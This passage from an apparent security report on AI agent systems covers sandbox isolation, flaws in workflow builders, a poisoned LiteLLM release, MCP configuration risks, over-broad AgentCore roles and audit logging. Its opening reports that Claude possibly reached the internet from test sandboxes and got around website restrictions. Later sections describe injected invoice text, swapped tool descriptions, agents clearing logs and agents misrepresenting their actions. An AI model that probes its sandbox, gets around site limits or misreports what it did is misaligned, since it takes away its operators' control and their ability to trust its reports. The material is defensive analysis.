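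Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, from misconfigurations, in which somebody left an opening. Anthropic's review of recent evaluations inside its own sandbox tooling found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

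In other tests the web access was intentional. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in evaluations and in internal use. Even a flawless sandbox would not have prevented this, because the model used access that its operators had provided. In October Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

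### What each opening is for

A sandbox with no network, credentials or shared files would be easy to build but nearly useless, because it couldn't receive the ledger or use a library that wasn't already installed. According to BeyondTrust, S3 access from Sandbox mode was a key requirement for AWS's customers.

An agent that can install packages can handle file formats that nobody foresaw. But installation brings third-party code into the sandbox and, as OpenAI learned, requires a connection to something that itself has internet access. An operator can install a large set of packages in advance and close the connection, but then has to trust and update all of them, and the agent can't add any that are missing. Web access gives the agent current facts but occasionally exposes it to hostile pages. An evaluation can use saved copies of pages instead, with some loss of realism, but saved copies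 don't help an employee who wants today's exchange rate.

File sharing is the hardest to give up but perhaps the easiest to narrow. The invoice comparison needs two files and produces a short list of differences. The orchestration layer could fetch both files with the employee's rights, place them in a new microVM with no network or role, and delete the machine afterwards. Sonrai Security similarly recommends that when agents use AWS resources in predictable ways, developers write fixed functions for those uses and let the agent call them. This again gives a reviewer a short list of tools to check. A coding agent that must install, test and publish software can't work under such tight limits, so its operator has to decide which outside addresses it may reach and what it may send there.

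Even the closed microVM has to let one thing out, the program's result. That result enters the model's context like any other tool output, and if the invoice contained hostile text, the result may contain it too. The sandbox can keep the program from sending the ledger to a stranger, but it doesn't control what the assistant does next with its mail tool.

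## What do workflow software and cloud platforms add to the risk?

In the invoice example, the closed microVM depends on other software to fetch the two files, start the machine, pass its result to the model and later send the draft to the finance system. That software holds a login or key for every service it connects to, accepts requests and documents from outside, and often runs code too. An intruder who takes it over can use these credentials directly, without having to trick the model.

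Few firms write all of this themselves. Some use a workflow builder, in which staff connect the steps on a screen, or an agent framework, a code library that supplies the loop of model and tool calls. Many also run a model gateway, which gives their applications a single interface to several companies' models and holds an account key for each. Connector packages link the system to databases and other services. Most of this software is open source and has familiar kinds of flaws. Making the model better at resisting injected text would fix few of them.

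### Workflow builders

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, and IBM handles its vulnerability reports. Through version 1.12.8, automatic login was on by default, which made every visitor an administrator without a password. According to a note in the code, the setting "should only be used in development environments".

In 2026 IBM published an advisory on a Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Automatic login gave administrator rights to any caller on the network, and a feature meant to validate code also executed that code. Outsiders who could reach this feature could take over any default installation of versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. In August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively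 Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Firms that upgraded had to do so again soon after, because IBM disclosed four more flaws on October 28. Two of them have a severity of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. They affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). IBM describes one of the four as an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control. Another exposes servers through the feature that lists Langflow's workflows as MCP tools. A third lets someone whose account has few privileges get Langflow's built-in assistant to submit code that runs on the server, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. The only fix is to upgrade to version 1.13.0, which also turns automatic login off by default. As of October 30, neither of the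 two worst flaws was in CISA's catalog, but six older Langflow flaws were.

Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Techzine reports that attackers used a Langflow flaw from earlier in 2026 before anyone had published working exploit code. The security company Endor Labs believes the attackers worked out how to exploit it from the advisory.

A comparable builder, n8n, has had similar vulnerabilities. One let a logged-in user run code with all the privileges of n8n itself. The developers patched it in December 2025, and CISA later added it to the catalog and gave US federal agencies two weeks to update, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*. Techzine reports another from January 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10. Workflow builders are designed to run code that users supply, so a missing login check can give an attacker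 control of the whole server and access to the credentials stored on it, whereas in another program it might expose a page of data.

### A poisoned gateway

LiteLLM is a model gateway that developers install 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python code. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware that searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its own releases.

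Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) links to an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate because it runs the index and took the packages down. LiteLLM's maintainers also advise users to check anything they installed over a period of more than five hours. Like MCP's download figures, these totals are not counts of users.

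PyPI used the download rate to estimate how many developers install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. The malicious versions got

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152 \text{ minutes}} \approx 780 \text{ per minute},$$

or about 46 percent of that. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations had not been pinned, meaning that nobody had fixed the version in advance. LiteLLM's official container image does pin its components, and customers who ran it escaped.

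Many others installed LiteLLM indirectly, as a dependency of other software. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88 percent of them did not restrict versions tightly enough to keep the malware out. A firm that installed an agent framework could therefore have received the malware with it.

Within a week, the maintainers released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system. But upgrading does not stop an attacker from using a stolen key, so they told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it. On a gateway, these can include the credentials for the firm's accounts with all its model providers.

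PyPI recommends lock files, which record a fingerprint of every package, and a cooldown, a setting that refuses any release less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have prevented this infection. But it would also have kept Langflow's users on a vulnerable version for three days after the fix came out, when attackers may already be working from the advisory. PyPI suggests letting security updates skip the wait, and two common update tools already do this by default. Most firms probably need both the cooldown and the exemption for security updates, since break-ins have come through both new releases and outdated ones.

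### Connectors and skills

The same mistakes turn up in packages that connect agents to databases. Akamai found vulnerabilities in three popular MCP servers, for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. The Pinot flaw has a severity of 10. The Doris server built SQL from unchecked input, which allowed SQL injection, a problem that older software had already solved. The other flaws were missing authentication and data that anyone could read without logging in.

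For *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro researchers used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers and then checked a portion of the findings. Only 4.1 percent of the flaws that the AI reported were exploitable. From this they estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories, or 3.1 to 8.6 percent, contain an exploitable flaw. A repository may have thousands of users or none, so the share of running systems with such a flaw could be quite different.

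Agents also install skills, packages that combine code with written instructions for the model. In *Trust No Skill*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared the descriptions of all 49,943 skills in the registry of OpenClaw, an agent platform, with their contents. In 80 percent of skills, the description omitted something the skill did or listed an ability it never used. Most of these mismatches were careless documentation. But the study's tool flagged 5 percent of the skills for mandatory review because they combined abilities in a suspicious way, such as reading a secret and then sending data out. A scanner that checks abilities one at a time would miss this combination, because reading a file and using the network are each routine. Wu and colleagues call the flagged skills candidates for review, since a classifier selected them and nobody confirmed the attacks by running them.

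### The dispute over MCP's local transport

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the host application starts it as a program and exchanges messages with it through the operating system, an arrangement called the STDIO transport. The host reads the command that starts the server from a configuration, and MCP's official software kits run whatever command they find there.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in the design of MCP, with "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". OX's researchers ran commands on six live production platforms and reported flaws in ten products, three of which had a patch at publication. OX asked Anthropic to change the official kits, but Anthropic declined because the behavior was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers the transport a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking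 what goes into the configuration. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, says OX first made contact on January 7, 2026, after Anthropic had handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation.

The purpose of this transport is to start a program, so Anthropic has a point. An employee who edits the configuration on a laptop could have run the same command without MCP, so no trust boundary fails. A boundary does fail when a web application lets strangers fill in the configuration, or when hostile text leads a coding assistant to change it. OX considers five coding tools vulnerable, including Cursor, VS Code and Claude Code, but the attack worked without any user action only in Windsurf.

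The systems at risk are therefore those that accept a configuration from someone less trusted than their owner. OX found a little over 7,000 servers on the public internet (7,374, according to flyingpenguin). Its widely cited figure of 200,000 is an estimate that extends well beyond those servers, and it is not a count of the systems that accept such configurations. Kale nevertheless repeats it as a measure of MCP's exposure.

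OX makes a stronger case about where to put the fix. It proposes that the official kits either accept only servers declared in advance or limit which commands they run, so that every product built on them inherits the protection. The second option looks weaker, because Upsonic, one of the ten products, already limited the commands and OX's researchers got around the limit. They also got around the filtering in Flowise, another workflow builder. These two failures suggest that filtering outside configuration is unreliable. flyingpenguin goes too far in taking the Flowise case as proof that developers can't do the checking that Anthropic assigns to them, because a developer can refuse outside configuration altogether. Developers can also avoid the problem by letting users choose only from servers that an administrator has set up, as OX recommends.

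### What an exposed service proves

MCP servers can also run remotely and answer over the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that four days of scanning had found 12,520 such services at 8,758 addresses by April 28, 2026. By May 6 the number had passed 21,000, though part of that rise must come from the scan reaching more of the internet. Scanners can't find local servers, which have no internet address, so the Censys count neither supports nor refutes OX's.

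Censys requested each service's list of tools without logging in. A server that enforced MCP's optional authorization would have refused, so the 12,520 services counted all answered without requiring a login. Of these, 11,379 described at least one tool. Censys classified 1,056 services as offering direct database queries and 687 as offering control of the machine itself. About 90 had a tool whose name amounts to "run a command".

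Censys never called any of the tools, so it could not confirm that they work. A server may list its tools to anyone but require a personal token to use them. Other servers are abandoned experiments or templates with no database behind them. One was labelled as a corporate production server and listed what looked like API keys for 18 machines. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. Another was openly labelled as malicious and seems to be a teaching example.

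Almost nine in ten services reported the March 2025 version of MCP, which two later versions had already replaced. This may be mainly because the probe requested that version, since an MCP server normally agrees to the version a client requests if the server supports it.

So 12,520 is a good count of missing logins, but it doesn't reliably show how many break-ins are possible. It also leaves out every service on a company's internal network, where an intruder who already has some access could find more exposed services. Censys worries most about a single server that someone in a large organization put online without understanding what it exposed, and a total can't show whether such a server exists.

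### What a managed platform takes over

A firm can avoid running much of this software by renting a managed agent platform. Amazon's AgentCore provides a runtime for the agent's software, a memory store and a code interpreter, and the customer's AWS account adds storage for container images, roles and logs. Microsoft and Google sell similar platforms. The customer no longer has a server like Langflow's to patch, and probably gets stronger isolation than it would have built itself.

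The customer still has plenty to do. AWS's advisories and its replies to researchers, along with Sonrai Security's description of the preview version, imply roughly this division for AgentCore:

| Part | What AWS does | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and sandboxes | Runs and repairs them | Choose a network mode and secure any private network |
| Software kit for developers | Publishes corrected versions | Install them, and correct any modified copies |
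| Roles | Enforces them, and can generate one | Write a narrow role for each production agent |
| Record of code interpreter calls | Offers it for a fee | Turn it on |

The first row is the easiest for customers, who had nothing to install when AWS closed the DNS path out of its sandbox in April 2026. In the other rows, customers who do nothing remain exposed even after AWS has acted.

Hosting companies don't protect customers from their own unsafe decisions. Of the exposed MCP services Censys found, 2,801 were on Amazon's networks, 425 on Microsoft's Azure and 316 on Google Cloud. These differences probably reflect how many customers each company has more than how secure it is. On all three, the server's operator, usually a customer, had not required a login.

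### Roles that covered the whole account

AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an AgentCore agent with a single command. Depending on the customer's choices, it creates the runtime, a memory store, a place to store the agent's container image and the role the agent runs under. In April 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis showing that this role's permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the AWS account. They could have been limited to the new agent's own resources.

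An intruder who took over one such agent could download the container images of all the other agents and of unrelated programs in the same account. The role also allowed the agent to run code in every code interpreter and to start any other agent. The agent could read and alter another agent's memory if it knew the memory's identifier, and Unit 42 found one such identifier in a container image that the role allowed the agent to download. Unit 42 calls this combination of permissions "Agent God Mode".

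Access to interpreters matters because each custom interpreter has its own role. AWS checks whether the caller may use the interpreter, then runs the code with the interpreter's permissions, regardless of the caller's own. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* compares this to older AWS services that run code for their callers, where attackers have long used such roles to gain privileges.

There is a good reason for the separation. Code that a model has just written should often have fewer rights than the agent that requested it, and a separate role makes this possible. The trouble starts when the interpreter has more rights than the caller. Let $A$ be the actions that the agent's own role allows, $J$ the set of interpreters it may use, and $R_j$ the actions open to interpreter $j$. An intruder in control of the agent can then reach

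$$A \cup \bigcup_{j \in J} R_j.$$

Under delegation, a call carries only the rights that the employee and the assistant both have. Here, the agent gains the rights of every interpreter in $J$ in addition to its own. With the toolkit's role, $J$ contained every interpreter in the account, so an agent that answered questions about office hours could reach payroll files if just one interpreter had access to them.

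In the preview version, customers had no simple way to prevent this by restricting access to the interpreter itself. AWS lets owners of many sensitive resources attach a list of who may use them, but AgentCore did not support such lists, according to Sonrai Security. The alternative was an organization-wide rule, which ordinary developers usually have no authority to set.

Unit 42 reported the roles to AWS in November 2025. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the roles are "designed for development and testing purposes", and its security team told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". Customers who read the warning have clear guidance, and an intruder must compromise an agent before they can use the role.

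Experience with other defaults suggests that the warning offers weak protection. Langflow's automatic login carried much the same warning, and attackers still exploited a flaw that depended on that login. Up to half of LiteLLM's installations took the newest version because nobody had specified another. This evidence is indirect because it concerns other products, and Unit 42 does not say how many production agents run with the toolkit's role.

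AWS's distinction between testing and production works only if a firm also keeps its experiments in a separate account. The role covers the whole account, so an agent that a developer set up for a test could reach the memories and images of production agents in the same account, even if the firm had written a careful role for each of those. Using separate accounts is common practice, but a developer who wants to try out a one-command toolkit may not think of it.

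Microsoft, like Amazon, has shipped a default that was too permissive, in how early previews of Azure AI Search handled queries without a user token. Microsoft then changed that default, as IBM did with Langflow's automatic login. Such changes protect customers who run the new version, even if they never read a warning. The AgentCore findings don't justify ranking Amazon below Microsoft or Google, because researchers have examined AgentCore closely and tend to find flaws where they look.

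### Two flaws in one function

AgentCore's Python software kit includes a function that installs packages in the code interpreter, using a command built from package names that an application supplies. In June 2026 AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed that the function checked those names against an incomplete list of forbidden elements. A crafted name could make the installer fetch packages from an outsider's source or expose files in the sandbox. AWS fixed this in version 1.6.1 of the kit.

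Thirty-six days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed another flaw of the same type in the same function. The flaw could let a logged-in user run any command in the sandbox, and it affected every version before 1.18.1. A customer who had installed only the June fix was still vulnerable. Sergio Garcia, whom AWS credits with the first report, helped with the second, along with a BeyondTrust team.

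A way to run commands in the interpreter can be harmful even though the interpreter exists to run arbitrary code. Some applications let users name a package but not submit code, and those applications relied on that restriction. The interpreter's role and network mode would determine what an attacker could do next.

AWS's June bulletin told customers who couldn't upgrade to keep outside text away from the function and use a fixed list of approved packages. The July bulletin added model-generated text to what they should keep out, and said that applications needing flexible package names should check them against strict rules for valid names. Such rules are safer than another list of forbidden elements, but they don't show whether a package should be installed. An agent that chooses its own packages may pick one that has a valid name but contains malware. The LiteLLM package, for example,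 contained malware when some users installed it one morning.

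## Can an operator reconstruct what the system did?

Suppose a manager signs the payment draft, and a month later the real supplier asks why the firm hasn't paid. The money went to a stranger's account, and the firm needs to know where the assistant got the account number. It may have come from a forged invoice, an old note in memory, a supplier record that somebody altered, or a compromised package in the sandbox, and each needs a different fix. The finance system's log records only that the assistant created a draft with that number, and when.

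### What the firm would need to have kept

The context is the most important record because it contains all the information the model had apart from its training. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, proposes that operators record the context by version number, or in full if there are no versions or the agent can write to its own memory. It also proposes that they record the origin of all outside data and keep a tamper-resistant record of changes to memory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping each component's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and identifiers, so that investigators can work out how each component contributed to an incident.

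If a document can change, a pointer to it is not enough to reconstruct what the system read. A month later, the invoice may still be in the mail archive, but the indexer may have rebuilt its chunks and a later session may have replaced the memory note. Tool descriptions can change too, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the malicious server swapped its description after the second use. A log of only tool names might have shown nothing unusual.

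| Record | Layer that holds it | Who usually owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | Orchestration layer | The firm, or the assistant's vendor |
| Versions of the model and the standing instructions | Model provider; orchestration layer | The model's developer; the firm or vendor |
| Documents and memory notes retrieved, as they read that day | Retrieval layer and memory store | The firm or vendor |
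| Tool descriptions in force | Host application, which received them from each server | The firm or vendor; the server's operator controls the text |
| Arguments and results of each call | Connector and finance system | The firm; the finance software's vendor |
| Identity and permissions used | Authorization server and finance system | The firm's administrators |
| Approvals | Host application, and finance system for the signature | The firm or vendor |
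| Code run, and its output | Orchestration layer; the sandbox often disappears afterwards | The firm or the cloud provider |

No single party owns all of this. If a vendor runs the orchestration layer, the firm has to ask that vendor for the context.

### Traces and spans

Ordinary software has a similar problem, since one online purchase may pass through dozens of programs. Engineers deal with it by recording each operation as a span, which contains the operation's start, end and outcome, the span's own ID, and the ID of the span that started it. These IDs link the spans into a tree, called a trace. In the invoice example, the employee's request is at the root, with spans below it for the document search, each call to the model, the comparison program and the creation of the draft.

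OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for such records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for AI systems. The record of a model call, called a span, must include the operation and the provider. It should also include the number of tokens used and the name of the model that answered, which can differ from the model requested. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, classifiers passed many requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model.

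Most of the data needed to investigate the payment is optional in OpenTelemetry. The "opt-in" fields include the standing instructions, messages, model output, tool definitions, tool-call arguments and results, and retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry tells developers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Even when a developer opts in, the record of a retrieved document need contain only an ID and a relevance score. If someone later edits the document, the ID will lead to text the model never received. The standard fields for a tool call also omit who approved it and whose credential it used. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' software may not be able to interpret them.

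OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, and its *Moved* page now directs readers there. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21. Software that adopted an early version is supposed to keep using it by default during the transition, so two systems that both follow the conventions may use different names for the same field.

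The same article warns that a gateway can record the model calls that pass through it but misses searches, planning and tools that run inside the application. A firm that logs only at the gateway would have a record of the assistant's conversation with the model, but perhaps nothing from the sandbox.

### Following one request across companies

A tree of spans stays connected only if every program passes the trace's ID to the next one. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines a field for this, *traceparent*, which contains the IDs of the trace and the calling span. The July 2026 version of MCP specifies where this field and two companion fields go in an MCP message. According to Model Context Protocol, a trace that starts in the host application can then follow a tool call through the client, the MCP server and whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree.

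MCP's changelog lists this as a minor change. Several software kits already carried the ID this way, and MCP documented the practice mainly because a kit that named the field differently would break the trace. Servers don't have to read the ID or record anything. MCP's own Python kit gained tracing in March, but it records spans only if the user configures OpenTelemetry (Kludex, 2026, *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*). Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, had to patch private parts of the older Python package to connect server spans to the client's trace, according to its documentation. The newer package carries the ID without such patches.

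The chain can also end at a company boundary. If the finance vendor records the trace ID, the firm can ask for the matching entries instead of guessing from timestamps, but the vendor still has to hand them over. The ID links records but doesn't prove who sent a request, because any caller can copy it.

July's limit on when servers may question users also helps investigators a little, because each question now belongs to a call that the user or the agent started.

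The maintainers also deprecated MCP's built-in logging feature, which let servers send log messages to clients. They argue that mature logging tools already do this better and that the feature added work for every client and server. Developers of local servers can write logs to the operating system's error output instead, and others can use OpenTelemetry. The feature still works, but the Python kit warns anyone who uses it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*. Once the maintainers remove it, a firm that relies on another company's remote server will need a separate arrangement to see that server's logs.

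### Records that were missing

In its May guidance, the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs at all or "record only minimal operational metadata". Some also have no way to codify a user's approval, so an investigator may not be able to tell what the user agreed to. The agency wants logs to contain a traceable sequence of actions across sessions, the source of each request, and signs of trouble such as malformed messages and failed authorization. It does not say how many implementations it examined, so "many" could mean most of them or only a minority.

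Amazon's AgentCore had a narrower gap. In its 2025 preview, CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, logged the creation of a code interpreter by default but not its use. Sonrai Security says AWS classed each use as a "data event", and customers must turn on logging for these events and pay to store the records. Because the interpreter runs with its own role, Sonrai calls an unrecorded use "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption". In the payment case, the firm could have identified who created the interpreter but not who ran code in it, and turning on this logging after the theft would not have recorded the earlier uses.

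Customers could fix that gap with a setting, but they could not see a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving the usual log entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause this deliberately. An employee preparing to leave for a competitor could have read files through Copilot without the log recording it. Korman found the problem by accident while testing his company's product, so other customers had probably lost entries unintentionally.

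The record apparently depended on the form of Copilot's answer, which a user could influence. A sounder design would apply complete mediation to logging by having the component that opens the file also write the log entry, regardless of the model's later output.

Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman says Microsoft told him it would not assign the flaw a public vulnerability number because the fix would reach customers automatically and they had nothing to do. When he objected, he says, Microsoft added that in such cases it reserved these numbers for "critical" flaws. That is consistent with EchoLeak, which also required no customer action but was rated critical and received a number. Korman also says Microsoft told him on August 14 that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw.

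Microsoft's reasoning applies to the software but not to the logs it had already written. An automatic update can't restore missing entries, so customers still needed to stop treating their earlier logs as complete. The problem also predated Korman's report. The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had demonstrated it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Nobody has published a count of the missing entries.

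### How often an investigator finds the cause

Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two scores for it. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a method picks the exact step. Agent accuracy requires only that the chosen step belong to the right agent, so a method can score well on it while picking the wrong step. The *RecordRoute* method (November 2026) must also identify the type of error.

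Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that were answering research questions or repairing software. Experts labeled the decisive step in each run, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attributed the failure to that component. In the invoice example, they would attribute it to the comparison with the firm's records, if the assistant had one and it missed the forged number.

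An automated investigator with complete traces identified the right component in 65.9 percent of cases but the right step in only 30.3 percent. The table shows how the same method performed when Chen and colleagues removed information or let it rerun the system.

| Evidence available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
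| Without task and system details | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

These figures apply when the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy on complete traces fell to 26.1 percent. The firm in the payment case would know the supplier's real account number, but an operator who only suspects that something went wrong is worse off.

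People find the task hard too. Before the experts compared answers, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the automated errors may reflect real uncertainty about where a failure began. The strongest models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's best models can do. The losses from missing inputs are likely to last longer, because better models can't recover text that wasn't saved.

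Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this dependence in a more controlled way in *TelemetrySuffBench*, using 312 artificial traces, 216 of them with a planted fault. In each faulty run, one component chose a reference to the wrong record, such as an order or ticket. Nothing looked wrong until a later step followed the reference and successfully updated that record. A stored memory or an assistant's early choice of the wrong supplier can cause the same kind of delayed failure.

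Given the full trace, five leading models identified the step where the fault began between 33.8 and 97.2 percent of the time. Zhu and Pu then reduced the same traces to fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still detected almost every fault, scoring at least 99.5 percent on a measure that counts both missed faults and false alarms. But no model located the origin in more than 0.5 percent of traces, or about one in 216. An operator with only these records would know that the payment failed but could almost never find out why.

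The missing information was which reference the component had chosen. When Zhu and Pu hid only that decision, every model's accuracy in identifying where the fault began fell to zero. They had built the faulty traces in pairs that differed only in the fault's origin. Hiding the decision made the two traces in each pair identical, so no method could average better than 50 percent on them.

When the records don't establish a cause, a careful investigator would decline to name one. But two of the five models named one every time. Stricter instructions about evidence reduced unsupported answers from the other three by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. A firm that uses a model to analyze its traces should expect some confident answers that the records can't support.

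OpenTelemetry's optional message fields might contain the missing decision, so an operator who turns them on would probably do better than this test suggests. The artificial faults also followed a single pattern, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries to mislead the investigation. In a real case, an automated investigator would read the hostile invoice in the trace and be exposed to the same injected text as the assistant.

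### What complete logs leave uncertain

Even if the firm had kept everything, the entries for the forged payment would look ordinary. The token was valid, the assistant had the right to create drafts, and it read an invoice before creating a draft, as it does every day. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools tuned to normal behavior may miss an intruder who acts under a trusted identity. The forged payment differs from an honest one in the content of the invoice, and to recognize the difference, an investigator would need the supplier's true account number, which is not in the trace.

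An agent with enough access can also damage the evidence. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clear the firewall logs as well, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. Operators can protect log entries by sending them to storage that the agent can't alter, but an action the agent was misled into taking will still look the same in the logs as a legitimate one.

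An operator may not be able to reproduce an incident by rerunning the system, as investigators often do with ordinary software. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same context can lead to a different action. Some providers accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result, according to OpenTelemetry. The provider may also have changed the model since the incident.

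If the invoice misleads the model 5 percent of the time, there is about a 36 percent chance that 20 independent reruns all look normal. Twenty clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that the invoice was harmless. The firm can learn more by running the saved context many times with the suspicious sentence and many times without it, then comparing the rates of bad drafts. For this it needs the exact context, and it should replace the finance system with a stand-in so that the reruns don't create more drafts. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy by only three percentage points.

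A model's own explanation of its actions may be incomplete or wrong. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and the trace might include a sentence such as "the supplier has changed banks, so the new number applies". The model generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of its output. The sentence can affect what follows, but it is not guaranteed to include everything that influenced the action. An explanation requested after the incident is even less reliable, because the model composes it from the transcript, with no record of the calculation that produced the call. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may misrepresent their actions.

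Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, and Wang points out that even full use of the conventions does not expose hidden reasoning. When the reasoning text is available, it is best treated as a hypothesis to test with reruns.

### The cost of keeping everything

A complete trace of the invoice request contains the invoice, parts of the ledger, the employee's messages and the supplier's bank details. A trace of a question about pay contains salaries. The engineers who maintain the assistant usually need to read traces, but few of them should be able to read the payroll folder. As with the search index, data copied into a trace loses the original file's permissions unless the firm adds its own controls.

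OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. Operators can leave it out of the trace, which is the default. They can store it in the spans, which suits testing or systems whose trace storage meets the privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, the project recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only references in the spans. Engineers could then see the span tree and the timings, while a smaller group could open the content during an investigation.

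Separate storage also helps with volume. An agent's context usually grows at every step, because the orchestration layer sends the earlier text again. If each of $n$ steps adds $m$ tokens, saving the full context every time takes

$$m(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, that is 2.55 million tokens, although the run contained only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. Storing each piece once and recording which pieces each step used avoids most of the repetition. It also requires careful versioning, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists the efficient collection, versioning and storage of such records among the open research problems.

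Operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A firm that keeps one in ten at random has a 90 percent chance of discarding the trace it later needs. OpenTelemetry suggests uploading content to separate storage even for requests that the sampling rule skips, so that the content is preserved.

Redaction reduces the exposure, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests it for incident reports, with fuller logs available if investigators need them. Redacting the original traces is riskier. A filter that removes bank details from every trace protects the suppliers, but in this case it also removes the account number the firm is trying to follow.

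Firms face a similar compromise in deciding how long to keep traces. Traces accumulate secrets that an intruder could find, so a firm has good reason to delete old ones. But Bedrock can keep an agent's memories for up to a year. If the firm deletes its traces after 90 days, a false note in the agent's memory about a supplier's bank account can outlast the only record of where it came from.

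## What can customers, auditors and regulators check?

Firms that run their own assistant can decide what to record and how long to keep the records, but firms that rent one have to rely on what the vendor publishes or agrees to share, and on what they can learn by using the product.

### What a paying customer sees

When a firm rents an assistant, its employees see the answers, often with a list of sources, and its administrators usually get a log of who used the assistant and when. The vendor's standing instructions to the assistant, often called the system prompt, stay on the vendor's servers, as do its filters and any tools it runs itself, such as web search.

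Customers may not know which model answered, because the same assistant can send two questions to different models in different companies' data centers. The Next Web describes three tiers for requests to Apple's rebuilt Siri. Simple requests stay on the phone, and moderately complex ones go to Apple's servers. The third tier appears to be Google's cloud, which hosts a 1.2-trillion-parameter model built on Google's Gemini technology.

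A company that builds an assistant on a cloud platform sees more, because it writes the standing instructions and its own software runs many of the tool calls. The table shows what is typical, though products and contracts vary.

| | Customer of a finished assistant | Company building on a cloud platform |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Only if the vendor publishes them | Its own, but not any that the provider adds |
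| Model that answered | Often just a product name | Usually a model name in each response |
| Tools on the provider's servers | Perhaps a list of sources | The results, and sometimes the arguments |
| Filters | A refusal or a changed answer | The optional filters it set up, but not the provider's own detectors |
| Updates | Release notes, if there are any | It can often fix a dated model version, but the software around the model still changes |

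Some vendors, including Anthropic, publish the standing instructions for their own chat products. These show what the vendor wants the assistant to do, but readers can't confirm that the products use the published text.

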